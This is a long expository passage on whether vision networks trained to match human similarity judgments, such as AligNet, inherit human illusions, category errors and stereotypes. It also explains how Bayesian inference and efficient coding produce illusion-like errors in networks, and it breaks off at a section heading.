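# Human illusions, stereotypes and judgment biases in neural networks aligned with human representations

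## Human-aligned representations and what counts as an inherited error

A neural network that recognizes images places some close together and others far apart in its internal representation. Researchers sometimes retrain a network so that this arrangement matches the one people would make, because networks with a human-like arrangement often handle new material better. But people also see illusions, hold stereotypes and put things in the wrong category, so a network that learns from their judgments may pick up these errors along with the structure its designers wanted.

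In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) built a network that imitates 4.7 million human answers about which objects resemble each other. They then used it to fine-tune (train further) several vision networks, a method they call AligNet. The retrained networks agreed with people much more often, and in 32 of 40 comparisons they classified images better from a single labelled example per class. The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores the context in which people compare things, that people in different cultures may organize the world differently, and that human judgment is "full of flaws". They conclude that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable in a technical system.

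Their tests measure agreement with people and accuracy on image tasks. Neither number reveals whether a particular human error came along.

### Similarity judgments and the odd one out

A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network encodes an input. It can be written as a vector, a long list of numbers that gives a point in a space with many dimensions. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example in which the points for two sheep lie close together and the points for a sheep and a cake lie far apart. In a human-aligned representation, items that people judge to be more similar lie closer together. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the broader term, representational alignment, as the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree.

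Researchers can't directly measure such a vector in a person, so they infer the human arrangement from similarity judgments. They may ask people to rate pairs of objects from 0 to 10, or to lay out pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. In the simpler odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people pick the cake, which implies that they see the tapir and the sheep as the most similar pair. An advantage of this task is that participants need not agree on what a number on a rating scale means, as Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*.

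A network's answer to the same question comes from arithmetic on its vectors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network encodes the tapir as (2, 0), the sheep as (2, 1) and the cake as (0, 2). Multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up gives each pair a similarity: 4 for tapir and sheep, 2 for sheep and cake, 0 for tapir and cake. Tapir and sheep are the closest pair, so the cake is the odd one out. Researchers can also turn the three similarities into probabilities:

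p(tapir and sheep are the closest pair) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.87

The probabilities matter because some triplets are much harder than this one. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision networks pick the cat, apparently because they rely more on background color and texture.

People also disagree, which limits how well any network can score. Suppose 25 people see a knife, a table and a candelabra, and 12 pick the table, 8 the candelabra and 5 the knife. No single answer can match more than 12 of the 25. On a cat, a dog and a candelabra, almost everyone agrees and the limit is close to 100%. The average limit over many triplets is the noise ceiling. For THINGS, the collection of judgments behind AligNet, researchers gathered 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and found a ceiling of about 67%. Random guessing scores 33%, and the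 network that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained to imitate people reached 61.7%.

A noise ceiling, though, measures how much people agree, not whether they are right. If all 25 people made the same mistake on a triplet, the ceiling for that triplet would be 100%, and a network would have to make the same mistake to reach it.

Some published scores exceed the ceiling set by human agreement. On a second set of triplets, which compare broadly different kinds of things, the AligNet networks matched the majority answer 66 to 69% of the time, while individual people agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. A network can match the majority more often than a typical individual does because its training averages out individual quirks, but averaging does not remove errors that the majority makes.

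### Why anyone trains on human judgments

A set of labelled examples is compatible with many rules. If a photograph of a lizard is labelled "animal", the label could apply to everything that moves and breathes, everything green and mottled, or everything that sits among leaves. How a network extends the label depends on which images it already represents as similar. In a standard image classifier that Muttenthaler and colleagues examined, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colors or backgrounds. After alignment training, they were close to those of other animals, and the network extended the label as a person would have intended.

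Classifiers do not seem to acquire this arrangement simply by becoming more accurate. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022), Muttenthaler and colleagues compared a wide range of networks and found almost no correlation (r = 0.099) between accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and agreement with people on odd-one-out choices. Larger and more varied training data improved agreement, as did some training objectives, but network size and architecture made essentially no difference. This leaves room for human judgments to improve alignment.

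The mechanism that corrected the lizard example can also pass human errors on to a network. Suppose people go by body shape and place whales nearer to sharks than to cows. A network that copies this arrangement, and then receives one photograph of a shark labeled "fish", will tend to extend the label to whales. Nothing in the human judgments distinguishes this unwanted generalization from the wanted one about the lizard.

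### Four standards of error

In the whale example, it is correct to say that a whale resembles a shark in shape. The error comes only later, in calling the whale a fish.

Many similarity judgments have no correct answer. Lampinen and Greff show a triplet of lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle, on which people differ. When the AligNet researchers collected new judgments, they told participants that a choice could rest on what the objects are or on how they look, according to the paper's preprint (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). Participants can get little wrong under such instructions. An error appears only when somebody uses the similarity for a task with its own standard, and it helps to name that standard.

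The most familiar standard for judging error is physical fact, as when two lines have the same length but people see one as longer. *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception* cites the *APA Dictionary of Psychology*, which defines a visual illusion as a misperception that results from misinterpreting a stimulus. That definition contains a theory of what happens in the observer. *The Nature of Illusions* quotes the vision scientist Richard Gregory, who preferred to limit the word to systematic discrepancies from simple measurements with rulers, photometers and clocks. Gregory's definition is more useful for networks because it requires no view about what a network perceives.

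Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, objects that many different things can count as the reality from which an illusion departs. For example, in a photograph of two equally tall posts, the nearer post looks taller because it spans more pixels. A network that labels the posts equal is right about their physical height but wrong about their height in the image, so a test has to specify in advance which height the network should judge. Rogers also denies that "illusion" has any coherent definition, but a test with a specified measurement does not need the term.

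The whale example violates the standard of category fact. Biologists count whales as mammals because of their ancestry and anatomy, regardless of how people group sea animals.

Predictive validity applies to judgments about something hidden. People readily rate how honest strangers look, but checking those ratings requires data on how the strangers behave. The ratings are in error to the extent that they fail to predict that behavior. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that language models make selection decisions from the shape of a face, based on false inferences about trust and competence. This standard is narrower than a moral one, because a stereotype could predict something and still be a bad basis for deciding how to treat people. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) treats whether a preference is worth perpetuating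 as an ethical question, separate from whose preferences a system represents. This separation seems right, because measuring predictive validity can settle only the factual part.

The remaining standard is logic and probability, which one can apply without knowing any facts about the case. For example, rain and wind tomorrow cannot be more probable than rain tomorrow, so someone who judges rain and wind more probable has made an error, whatever the weather turns out to be.

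### Resemblance, correlation and intervention

A human-like error in a network counts as inherited only if fitting the network to human judgments caused it, meaning that the network would not make the error if it had been trained without them. The strength of the available evidence for this varies widely.

The weakest evidence that a network inherited an error is that it errs in the same direction as people. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested five vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, on this illusion. All five erred in the human direction, and by at least a comparable amount. The paper suggests that the models learned the bias from human descriptions of images, which record what people report seeing rather than the picture's geometry. Two observations support this explanation. The illusion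 is rare in training data, so the models probably did not memorize it. And in one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the part that processes the image retained accurate information about the angle, while the bias arose in the late layers of the language part. This shows where the bias arises in that model, but not that it would disappear if the model were trained without human descriptions.

Other causes can produce the same resemblance. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) studied vision-language models that report an illusion too readily, even in pictures altered to remove it. The paper favors lopsided training data as the explanation, because the web is full of genuine illusions with captions that explain them and has almost no altered versions. It considers inherited human perception unlikely as the main cause, partly because people can be fooled in either direction, depending on the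 design of the figure, whereas the models erred in only one. This error is different from the Watanabe bias, so the two papers do not contradict each other, but together they show that a human-like answer is weak evidence of its origin. Some networks also show illusion-like responses without being trained to match human judgments. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) lists several, including filters that reproduce brightness illusions after adapting to the statistics of natural images.

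Correlational studies provide somewhat better evidence. They compare many networks to see whether the more human-like ones show more of the error. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023) is close to this design. It found that larger vision-language models tended to answer more like people on illusions, although human-like answers were uncommon overall (15.6% on average, while in 35.4% of cases the model failed to recognize the illusion). But size isn't a measure of human alignment, and larger models may differ from smaller ones in many other ways, including how well they handle the question.

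Measuring human-likeness directly would help, but there are several kinds. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes whether a network depends on the image regions people look at, whether it groups objects into broad categories as people do, and whether it matches people on fine visual similarity. Agreement on image regions showed no significant relation to how easily people can interpret a network's features, while organization by broad categories appeared to matter. Anyone who claims that more human-like networks make more human errors therefore has to specify the kind of likeness.

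Only an intervention can show that a network inherited an error from human judgments. Researchers measure the error in a network, train one copy on human judgments, and measure the error again. They do the same with a second copy, using matched targets without the human judgments. If the error grows in the first copy but not in the second, the human judgments caused the increase.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses a design of this type for visual attention. It compares an untuned vision network with two tuned copies. One copy was tuned on maps of where people looked in each image, and the other on the same maps shuffled so that each image was paired with a different image's map. Any effect of extra training alone should appear in both copies. But people tend to look toward the middle of a photograph whatever it shows, and shuffled maps preserve that tendency. Both copies could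 therefore acquire it, and comparing them would not reveal it.

The AligNet preprint includes a control that avoids this problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated their procedure with an imitation target that had never received the human odd-one-out answers. For one standard network, agreement with people on THINGS triplets was 34.9% before retraining, 47.5% after the control procedure and 60.5% after the full one. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole rise of about 26 points to human judgments, although roughly half of it occurred without them. An error could also grow during alignment training for reasons unrelated to the human answers.

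Even this control reflects human influence, because its target network learned from millions of images paired with text, much of it written by people. An error that spreads through captions would reach both copies and cancel out in the comparison. The design therefore isolates only what the similarity judgments add, not all human influence on a network.

Whether researchers find an inherited error can also depend on where in the network they look. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* notes that systems with different representations can produce the same outputs, and that aligned representations do not guarantee aligned outputs. A network may represent whales as similar to sharks while a later layer still labels them mammals. To establish that a human error has reached a network's behavior, researchers have to test its outputs as well as measure the distances between its representations.

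## How training on human judgments copies errors that people share

AligNet uses a few million human choices to generate ten million artificial ones, then trains other networks on the artificial ones. A mistake that most participants make can pass through every stage, because each stage compares answers only with human answers or with those of a network fitted to human answers.

### From human choices to a teacher network

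The THINGS dataset contains 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects, one photograph per object. Muttenthaler and colleagues created the teacher network by using these choices to adjust SigLIP-So400m, a network that had learned from millions of images paired with text.

The researchers left the network's own weights alone and fitted only an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by a shift:

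x′ = Wx + b

Here x is the vector of 1,152 numbers by which the network encodes an image, W is a matrix with 1,152 rows and columns, b is a vector as long as x, and x′ is the adjusted vector. Similarities and probabilities then follow as in the tapir example. If S′ᵢⱼ is the similarity of x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ, the teacher's probability that i and j are the closest pair among images i, j and k is

q(i, j) = exp(S′ᵢⱼ) / [exp(S′ᵢⱼ) + exp(S′ᵢₖ) + exp(S′ⱼₖ)]

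Fitting W and b requires a target. If each person's choice served as the target, the teacher would learn from answers that express complete certainty, even on triplets where people disagree. A single choice doesn't reveal disagreement, so the researchers estimated it with VICE, a statistical model that gives every object an uncertain position on a set of dimensions. They drew 50 sets of positions, calculated the choice probabilities for each set and averaged them. These averages are the soft labels, written p*. The researchers then chose the W and b that minimize

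(1/n) Σₛ Σₚₐᵢᵣₛ p*ₛ log(p*ₛ / qₛ) + λ‖W − aI‖²

The outer sum runs over the n triplets, indexed by s, and the inner sum over the three pairs in each triplet. This part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the teacher's probabilities q are from the human probabilities p* and is zero only when the two are equal. The rest is a penalty that preserves the pretrained structure. I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The average of the diagonal entries of W is a, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if W only rescales the original vectors and grows as W rearranges them, and λ sets its strength. The fitted map raised the teacher's agreement with THINGS choices from 44.2% to 61.7%.

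The penalty answers a problem in earlier work. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, had fitted only one weight per feature. The weighted features explained nearly twice as much of the variation in human similarity ratings, but weights learned on fruits did not work on animals. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, fitted a whole matrix to THINGS. When nothing protected the original structure, only 12.2% of test images kept their nearest neighbor, and the network became worse at learning categories from a few examples. Their remedy, the gLocal transform, minimizes

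(1 − α)·L_global + α·L_local + λ‖W − aI‖²

L_global measures how poorly the transform fits the human choices, L_local measures how much each image's similarities to the other images change, and α balances the two. With this transform, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbor. Using the penalty without L_local already gave 73.7%, and AligNet's teacher uses only the penalty.

### From the teacher to the student

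Muttenthaler and colleagues also tried fine-tuning each network directly on the human choices. This usually made the networks worse at classifying images from one example. They agreed with THINGS less than the AligNet networks did, which suggests that they had overfitted, or learned peculiarities of the training data.

So the researchers had the teacher produce more data. They passed 1.28 million photographs from ImageNet through it, grouped the adjusted vectors into clusters, and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. For every triplet the teacher supplied three probabilities. A second network, the student, then adjusts all its weights to reproduce them, a procedure known as distillation. It minimizes

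(1/B) Σₛ Σₚₐᵢᵣₛ Pₛ log(Pₛ / Qₛ) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

P is the teacher's probabilities, Q is the student's, and B is the number of triplets in a training batch. θ is the student's current weights, and θ* is its weights before this training. λ again sets how strongly the penalty keeps θ close to θ*. Q is computed with the same formula as q, except that the student's similarities are first divided by 100, which makes its probabilities less extreme.

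Other methods use different human signals. DreamSim fits people's judgments of how similar images look. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) cites it among earlier work on alignment. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) uses brain recordings and tests the resulting network on THINGS choices.

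*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* shows a network picking up a human tendency in this way from maps of where people look. People gave small objects slightly more attention than large ones, a difference of 0.030 on the paper's scale. The untuned network gave large objects slightly more attention (−0.007), and a copy tuned on shuffled maps showed no difference. The copy tuned on the correct maps gave small objects more attention by 0.009, about a third of the human difference. Looking more at small objects isn't an error, but the training procedure would work the same way if it were.

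### Truth, shared error and noise

What such training copies is easiest to see when people judge a quantity that can be measured. Suppose that n people estimate the length of a line, and write the estimate of judge i as

yᵢ = t + d + uᵢ

where t is the true length, d is the shared error and uᵢ is the individual noise of that judge. The noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from judge to judge. The average estimate is then t + d + ū, where ū is the average of the n noise terms. Its expected squared error is

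E[(d + ū)²] = d² + 2d·E[ū] + E[ū²] = d² + σ²/n

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages zero, and the average of n independent noise terms has variance σ²/n.

If people overestimate a 100 mm line by an average of d = 5 mm, with a standard deviation between judges of σ = 20 mm, then d² is 25 mm² and σ² is 400 mm².

| Judges | Squared shared error | Noise variance divided by n | Expected squared error |
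|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 29 |
| Unlimited | 25 | 0 | 25 |

With four judges, most of the error is noise, so adding more judges reduces it substantially. With 100 judges, shared error makes up 86% of what remains, and adding more judges can't reduce that part. The average approaches 105 mm as the number of judges grows, and a network that minimizes its squared distance from the judgments converges to the same value.

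A better loss function wouldn't help either, because the judgments contain no information that separates t from d. A 100 mm line that people overestimate by 5 mm produces the same data as a 105 mm line that they judge correctly on average. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the judgments, such as a measurement with a ruler.

The formula also assumes that the noise is independent across judges. If all the judges come from a similar background, any error that background produces behaves like d, even if people from other backgrounds would not make it.

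Odd-one-out choices work the same way, with probabilities in place of lengths. Suppose researchers ask people which of a whale, a shark and a cow is the odd one out by ancestry. The right answer is the shark, but 80% of people pick the cow, 15% the shark and 5% the whale. A network that reproduces these proportions has a divergence of zero, and one that gives each animal the same probability has a divergence of 0.49. A network that usually gets the answer right, giving the shark 90% and each of the others 5%, scores worst, with a divergence of about 1.95.

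AligNet removes much of the individual noise even though it doesn't collect many answers to each training triplet. Each object appears in about 7,600 of the 4.7 million choices, and a single map, defined by W and b, has to fit them all. Individual participants' quirks largely cancel out, but a tendency they share shifts the map in the same direction thousands of times.

### Agreeing with the majority more than people do

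Because of this averaging, the AligNet networks could match majority answers about broadly different kinds of things more often (65.7 to 68.6%) than individual people did (61.9%). These coarse triplets belong to a set called Levels, for which Muttenthaler and colleagues collected five answers per triplet. They compared each person's answer with the majority of the other four people's answers, but each network's answer with the majority of all five.

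A network can match the majority's answer more often than a person does without understanding the images any better. For example, if 60% of a large population picks image A in a triplet, 25% picks B and 15% picks C, a network that always answers A agrees with the majority every time, while a randomly chosen person agrees with it 60% of the time. With only five answers per triplet, the recorded majority is partly random, so both figures fall. If ties count as half a match, the network matches the majority of five 76% of the time, and a person matches the majority of the other four 50% of the time.

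This consistency is harmless, or even useful, when the majority is right or the question has no right answer. But if A is a mistake that 60% of people make, the network makes it every time, because it always picks the most likely answer. A network that sampled answers according to its probabilities would make the mistake 60% of the time, as people do.

The AligNet students retain information about how divided people are. On coarse triplets, their uncertainty correlated with how long people took to answer (0.48 to 0.51, compared with −0.01 to 0.18 before alignment). A user who sees only the top answer does not get this information.

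Exceeding human agreement doesn't prove that a network learned from people. On triplets with two images from one category and a third from another, people matched the majority 89.2% of the time, while a standard ImageNet classifier reached 93.7% before alignment training. On fine-grained triplets, which compare images within one category, the AligNet networks matched the majority less often than people did (58.9 to 62.9%, against 65.9%).

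### How an error spreads through synthetic labels

If people's choices group whales with sharks by body shape often enough, the fitted W gives more weight to whatever directions in the teacher's vectors encode a streamlined body in water. Because W applies to every image, it also changes the representations of photographs of dolphins and porpoises that no participant saw.

The error then affects the synthetic data twice. First, when the researchers cluster the adjusted vectors, whales may land in a cluster with fish, so that many triplets contain a whale, a fish and something unrelated. Second, the teacher supplies the answers for these triplets, and it assigns a high probability to the whale and the fish being the most similar pair. The student is therefore trained on consistent answers, without the human disagreement that might have hinted at a problem.

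The teacher fits human judgments imperfectly, so it adds errors of its own. If r is the teacher's error, the student learns from a target of t + d + r. More synthetic triplets help the student approach this target but do not move the target toward t. Using more than ten million triplets brought no further improvement on image tasks.

No experiment has traced a specific human error from people's judgments through a teacher network to its student, but two results from Muttenthaler and colleagues show that errors could pass this way. In the first, the control teacher, which was never trained on the human choices, matched people on 50.2% of coarse triplets. DINOv2, a network that had learned from unlabeled images, matched them on 57.4%. After training on the control teacher's answers, DINOv2 fell to 49.4%, having taken on its teacher's less human-like arrangement of images.

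The other result concerns images that were not part of the THINGS task. The researchers compared two copies of one network, one trained with the human-aligned teacher and the other with the control teacher, and found the 200 pairs of ImageNet images on which the copies disagreed most about similarity. Then 49 new participants rated how similar the content of each pair was. All 49 gave higher average ratings to the pairs that the human-aligned copy placed closer together. Training on people's judgments of 1,854 photographs had therefore brought the network closer to human judgments of new images, even for pairs within a single category.

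A shared teacher also makes its students resemble each other. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet networks with their original versions. Average agreement with human triplet choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%, and the representations of eight of the nine also had more in common with those of other networks than before. If a teacher has an error, its students can all make the same mistake, so comparing them may not reveal it.

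### What limits the copying

The 4.7 million human choices cover less than half a percent of the about 1.06 billion triplets that can be formed from 1,854 objects. Participants also didn't judge the length of lines or the honesty of strangers in this task, so AligNet can't have learned errors of that kind from it. Alignment training improved agreement with human ratings of animals and cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, furniture and vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few of these.

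The teacher's design prevents it from reproducing some human tendencies. S′ᵢⱼ always equals S′ⱼᵢ, so the teacher cannot represent the pattern, documented by psychologists, in which people find A more like B than B like A. It also gives each image one fixed vector, so it cannot capture judgments that change with context. In an example from Born and colleagues, people chose the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as context, they picked the canoe, while a model that ignored the context picked the dog. Accounting for context improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%, for AligNet networks as well as for ordinary ones.

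A linear map can only stretch and recombine what a network already encodes. Fitting such a map raised agreement with THINGS choices from 43.2% to 61.5% for a network trained on images and text, but only from 34.9% to 45.5% for an ImageNet classifier of the same size. Muttenthaler and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with gLocal and conjectured that ImageNet classifiers may lack the concepts people use to organize objects. A human error that depends on a missing concept would be equally hard to add. The student can get past this limit because all its weights change, but it learns from a teacher that was aligned using only a linear map.

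The preservation penalty adds to the loss whenever the transform rearranges the network's representations. Learning an error that affects many triplets can reduce the loss by more than the penalty adds, but learning an error about one unusual animal often can't. The penalty can also keep out rare but correct human insights, because it filters changes by how much they reduce the loss. It also preserves any human errors that the network had already learned from captions. In one test with gLocal, the researchers replaced the human choices with deliberately different ones. The transform either left the network as it was or made it substantially worse at image tasks, which suggests that the safeguards block bad answers only some of the time.

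### Broad categories dominate the scores

Alignment scores are a poor measure of how much human error a network has copied, because they depend heavily on broad categories. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into as few as eight classes, without any human similarity judgments. They correlated the distances between objects in each network with the distances implied by people's THINGS choices. A network trained on eight classes scored higher than every established model they tested, including CLIP and DINOv3, which had learned from far more images. Training on eight classes defined by hand, using the distinctions natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also produced higher scores than training on the usual thousand.

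The eight-class network did better for 82% of individual objects. Each object's score reflects its distances to all the others, most of which are in other categories, so this improvement doesn't necessarily show agreement on detail. A network can do well on gorillas mainly by placing them far from engines and asparagus.

Other common measures have a similar weakness. *Dogs aren't Cars* examines centered kernel alignment, a standard way to compare two networks, and finds that agreement on categories dominates the score whenever the images span many categories. Comparing networks on dog breeds alone revealed differences that the overall score had hidden. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report an easy and a hard feature of its input without mistakes. The easy feature accounted for over half of the variation in the network's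 internal activity and the hard one for about 5%. When representations were compared, this network looked almost the same as one that had learned only the easy feature. A human error about a few objects could likewise determine a network's answers about them but barely affect its alignment score.

The whale error can barely change the odd-one-out score. Any given object appears in 0.16% of random triplets drawn from 1,854 objects, so even if a network changed its answer on every triplet that contains a whale, its score would move by at most 0.16 percentage points. Detecting the error requires a separate set of triplets that pair whales with fish and with land mammals, scored against both biological classification and human judgments.

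## Illusions and biases as by-products of adaptive inference

A network can make human-like errors without copying them from people. When a signal is noisy, an estimate that leans toward what is common is more accurate on average but predictably wrong about uncommon things. Vision scientists explain many illusions as results of this adaptive inference, and the same reasoning applies to any system that learns from a similar world with imperfect measurements.

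### Why the best estimate is biased

Suppose an observer judges the heights of people far away. Heights in the population have mean μ and variance τ². For a person of true height t, the observer gets a measurement m, which equals t plus noise that averages zero and has variance σ². If both heights and noise follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible height after the measurement:

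p(t | m) ∝ exp[−(m − t)² / 2σ²] · exp[−(t − μ)² / 2τ²]

The first factor is the likelihood, which falls as t moves away from the measurement. The second is the prior, which falls as t moves away from the population average. Their product peaks where

(m − t) / σ² = (t − μ) / τ²

Solving for t gives the estimate

t̂ = w·m + (1 − w)·μ, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is an average of the measurement and the prior mean, each weighted by its reliability (1 divided by its variance). No other rule has a lower average squared error. But over many measurements of a person of height t, the estimate averages t + (1 − w)(μ − t), so it tends to be too low for people taller than μ and too high for people shorter than μ. The expected squared error for a person of height t is w²σ² + (1 − w)²(t − μ)².

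For example, let heights average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and let the measurement noise also have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Then w is 0.5.

| True height (cm) | Average estimate (cm) | Squared error using the prior | Squared error using the measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 170 | 25 | 100 |
| 180 | 175 | 50 | 100 |
| 200 | 185 | 250 | 100 |
| Whole population | 170 | 50 | 100 |

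Using the prior halves the average squared error and helps for the roughly 92% of people whose height is within 17 cm of the mean. For someone 200 cm tall, it makes the squared error two and a half times as large. The average estimate of a hundred such observers would still be close to 185 cm, so they share the error even though each uses the best available rule.

### A prior for slow motion

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used this reasoning to explain why a drifting pattern of stripes looks slower at low contrast, an effect that may lead drivers to speed up in fog. Their model assumes that local measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion, with a prior centered on zero speed. For a pattern that moves along one dimension, its estimate reduces on average to

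v̂ = v · S / (S + σ²/σₚ²)

Here v is the true speed, σ is the noise in the image measurements, σₚ is the spread of the prior, and S is the sum of the squared brightness gradients across the image. The formula is the same weighted average as before, with a prior mean of zero. If S is nine times σ²/σₚ² at full contrast, the estimate is 90% of the true speed. Because S is proportional to the square of contrast, halving the contrast cuts S to a quarter and lowers the estimate to 69% of the true speed.

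The model also explains some errors in perceived direction. A moving edge, seen alone, reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to itself, so an observer has to combine information from several edges. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both. The thin rhombus's edges are nearly parallel, so they provide nearly the same information. At low contrast this leaves many velocities plausible, and the prior favors a diagonal one because it is slower.

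Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of low-contrast rhombuses, from thin to fat. As the rhombuses got fatter, the direction people reported shifted gradually toward the true one, and the model fitted this shift well by adjusting only the ratio of σ to σₚ. Varying this ratio a hundredfold changed the size of the predicted error, but the model never predicted a smaller error for the thin rhombus than for the fat one.

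### Errors away from what is common

A weighted average can only pull estimates toward common values, yet people often err in the opposite direction. A line tilted slightly from vertical looks more tilted than it is, although vertical and horizontal lines are the most common in natural scenes. Similarly, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier, although large objects are usually heavier and a simple prior would therefore make the larger one feel heavier. *Visual-haptic weight illusions are explained by efficient coding* attributes this to how the senses encode common and uncommon combinations of size and weight.

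Wei and Stocker, in *Efficient coding provides a direct link between prior and likelihood*, worked out this kind of explanation for orientation. A perceiver with limited capacity does best to encode common values more finely than rare ones. The usual measure of fineness is Fisher information, J(θ), which is large when a small change in the stimulus θ changes the internal activity a lot relative to the noise. The most informative code satisfies

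√J(θ) ∝ p(θ)

where p(θ) is how often each value occurs.

A simple example shows why such a code biases estimates away from common values. On an internal scale, one step might cover 2° for tilts of less than 10° from vertical and 4° for larger tilts. Internal noise can shift a reading by one step either way, so a reading of 10° may have come from a line at 8°, 10° or 14°. If the probabilities are 25%, 50% and 25%, the best estimate is the weighted average, 10.5°, which is farther from vertical than the reading. This calculation already includes the prior, because each step of an efficient scale covers an equal share of the lines in the world.

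For small internal noise, Wei and Stocker derive the general result

b(θ) ≈ C · (1/p(θ)²)′

where b is the average error, C is a positive constant and the prime denotes the slope with respect to θ. Moving away from a common orientation lowers p and raises 1/p², so the error points away from the common value.

Noise in the stimulus itself, such as grain in a picture, makes every interpretation less certain but does not skew the uncertainty toward rare values. The prior then has more influence and pulls the estimate back toward common values. This matches human data, in which the error away from vertical and horizontal is largest when the stimulus is clean. In a later paper, *A Bayesian observer model constrained by Efficient coding can explain "anti-Bayesian" percepts* (2015), Wei and Stocker report that the model's predictions also match how people perceive the fineness of stripes.

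### The same errors in networks that never saw human judgments

If these errors come from the statistics of the world, they should appear in networks that learn from photographs without any human judgments of orientation. Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks*, using networks trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. They showed striped patches to one of these networks, AlexNet, and measured how much the activity in its early layers changed as the patches rotated. The layers were most sensitive to rotation near vertical and horizontal, as the efficient-coding formula predicts.

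To test whether this sensitivity leads to errors, the researchers added output units and trained them to report the orientation of noisy textures. The reported orientations erred away from the nearest vertical or horizontal, as people's do. The error grew as the textures became noisier, which fits Wei and Stocker's theory less well, since under that theory noise in the stimulus should have reduced the error.

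A second test used two classic illusions. In the Zöllner illusion, short oblique strokes make parallel lines appear to tilt, and in the Hering illusion, a fan of radiating lines makes straight lines appear to bend. Both fit a general human tendency to see acute angles as wider than they are. Benjamin and colleagues took another ImageNet network, VGG16, and trained a decoder to output the line orientation at every pixel, using tens of thousands of generated images of crossed lines. A mathematical filter provided the correct orientations for training. On both illusions, the decoder's errors were in the same direction as people's.

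People supplied the object names in ImageNet, but a label such as "tabby cat" contains no information about how tilted a line looks. The result doesn't extend to every illusion. *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks* (Ward, 2019) found that a similar network showed the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line, but not the other three illusions tested.

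To find out where the sensitivity comes from, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, changed the images used to train the networks. Networks with random weights did not show the human-like pattern. Networks retrained on photographs rotated by 45° became more sensitive to oblique lines and less sensitive to vertical and horizontal ones. They kept part of the original preference, which the researchers traced to the rectangular grid on which they process images. The color result was clearer, since a grid should not favor any hue. When the researchers shifted all the hues in the training images by 90°, the network's peaks of sensitivity shifted too.

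These experiments show that image statistics shape sensitivity, but they did not measure errors. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (Jeon, Choi and Kwon, 2025) examined both sensitivity and errors in one network. An encoder compresses a small image of stripes into five numbers, and a generator turns five numbers into an image. A third component, the discriminator, learns to tell the encoder's pairs of image and code from the generator's pairs. The encoder and generator learn to make these pairs indistinguishable and to reproduce the input accurately. The 20,000 training images contained varying amounts of noise, and most of the stripes were close to vertical or horizontal, as in natural scenes.

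After training, the network reproduced clean stripes accurately. As the input became noisier, the reproduced stripes clustered around vertical and horizontal, whatever the true orientation. Jeon and colleagues fitted a Bayesian observer to these outputs and found that the precision required for the fit rose steadily with input quality. The network had therefore learned to rely more on common orientations when the evidence was poor, without being given a prior.

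The researchers produced errors in the other direction by adding noise to the five-number code instead of the image. For stripes at 27°, the decoded orientations spread unevenly, with more weight on the side away from the common orientations, and their average moved that way. The error increased with more noise in the code, and also with a rule for combining the decoded orientations that penalizes large mistakes more heavily.

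The network learned its uneven code from the images, but the researchers supplied the internal noise and the combining rule, so the errors away from common values did not arise from training alone. The comparison with people is also only qualitative. Still, the training used no human judgments, and the direction of the error depended on where the noise was, as Wei and Stocker's theory predicts.

### Anchoring and the cost of thinking

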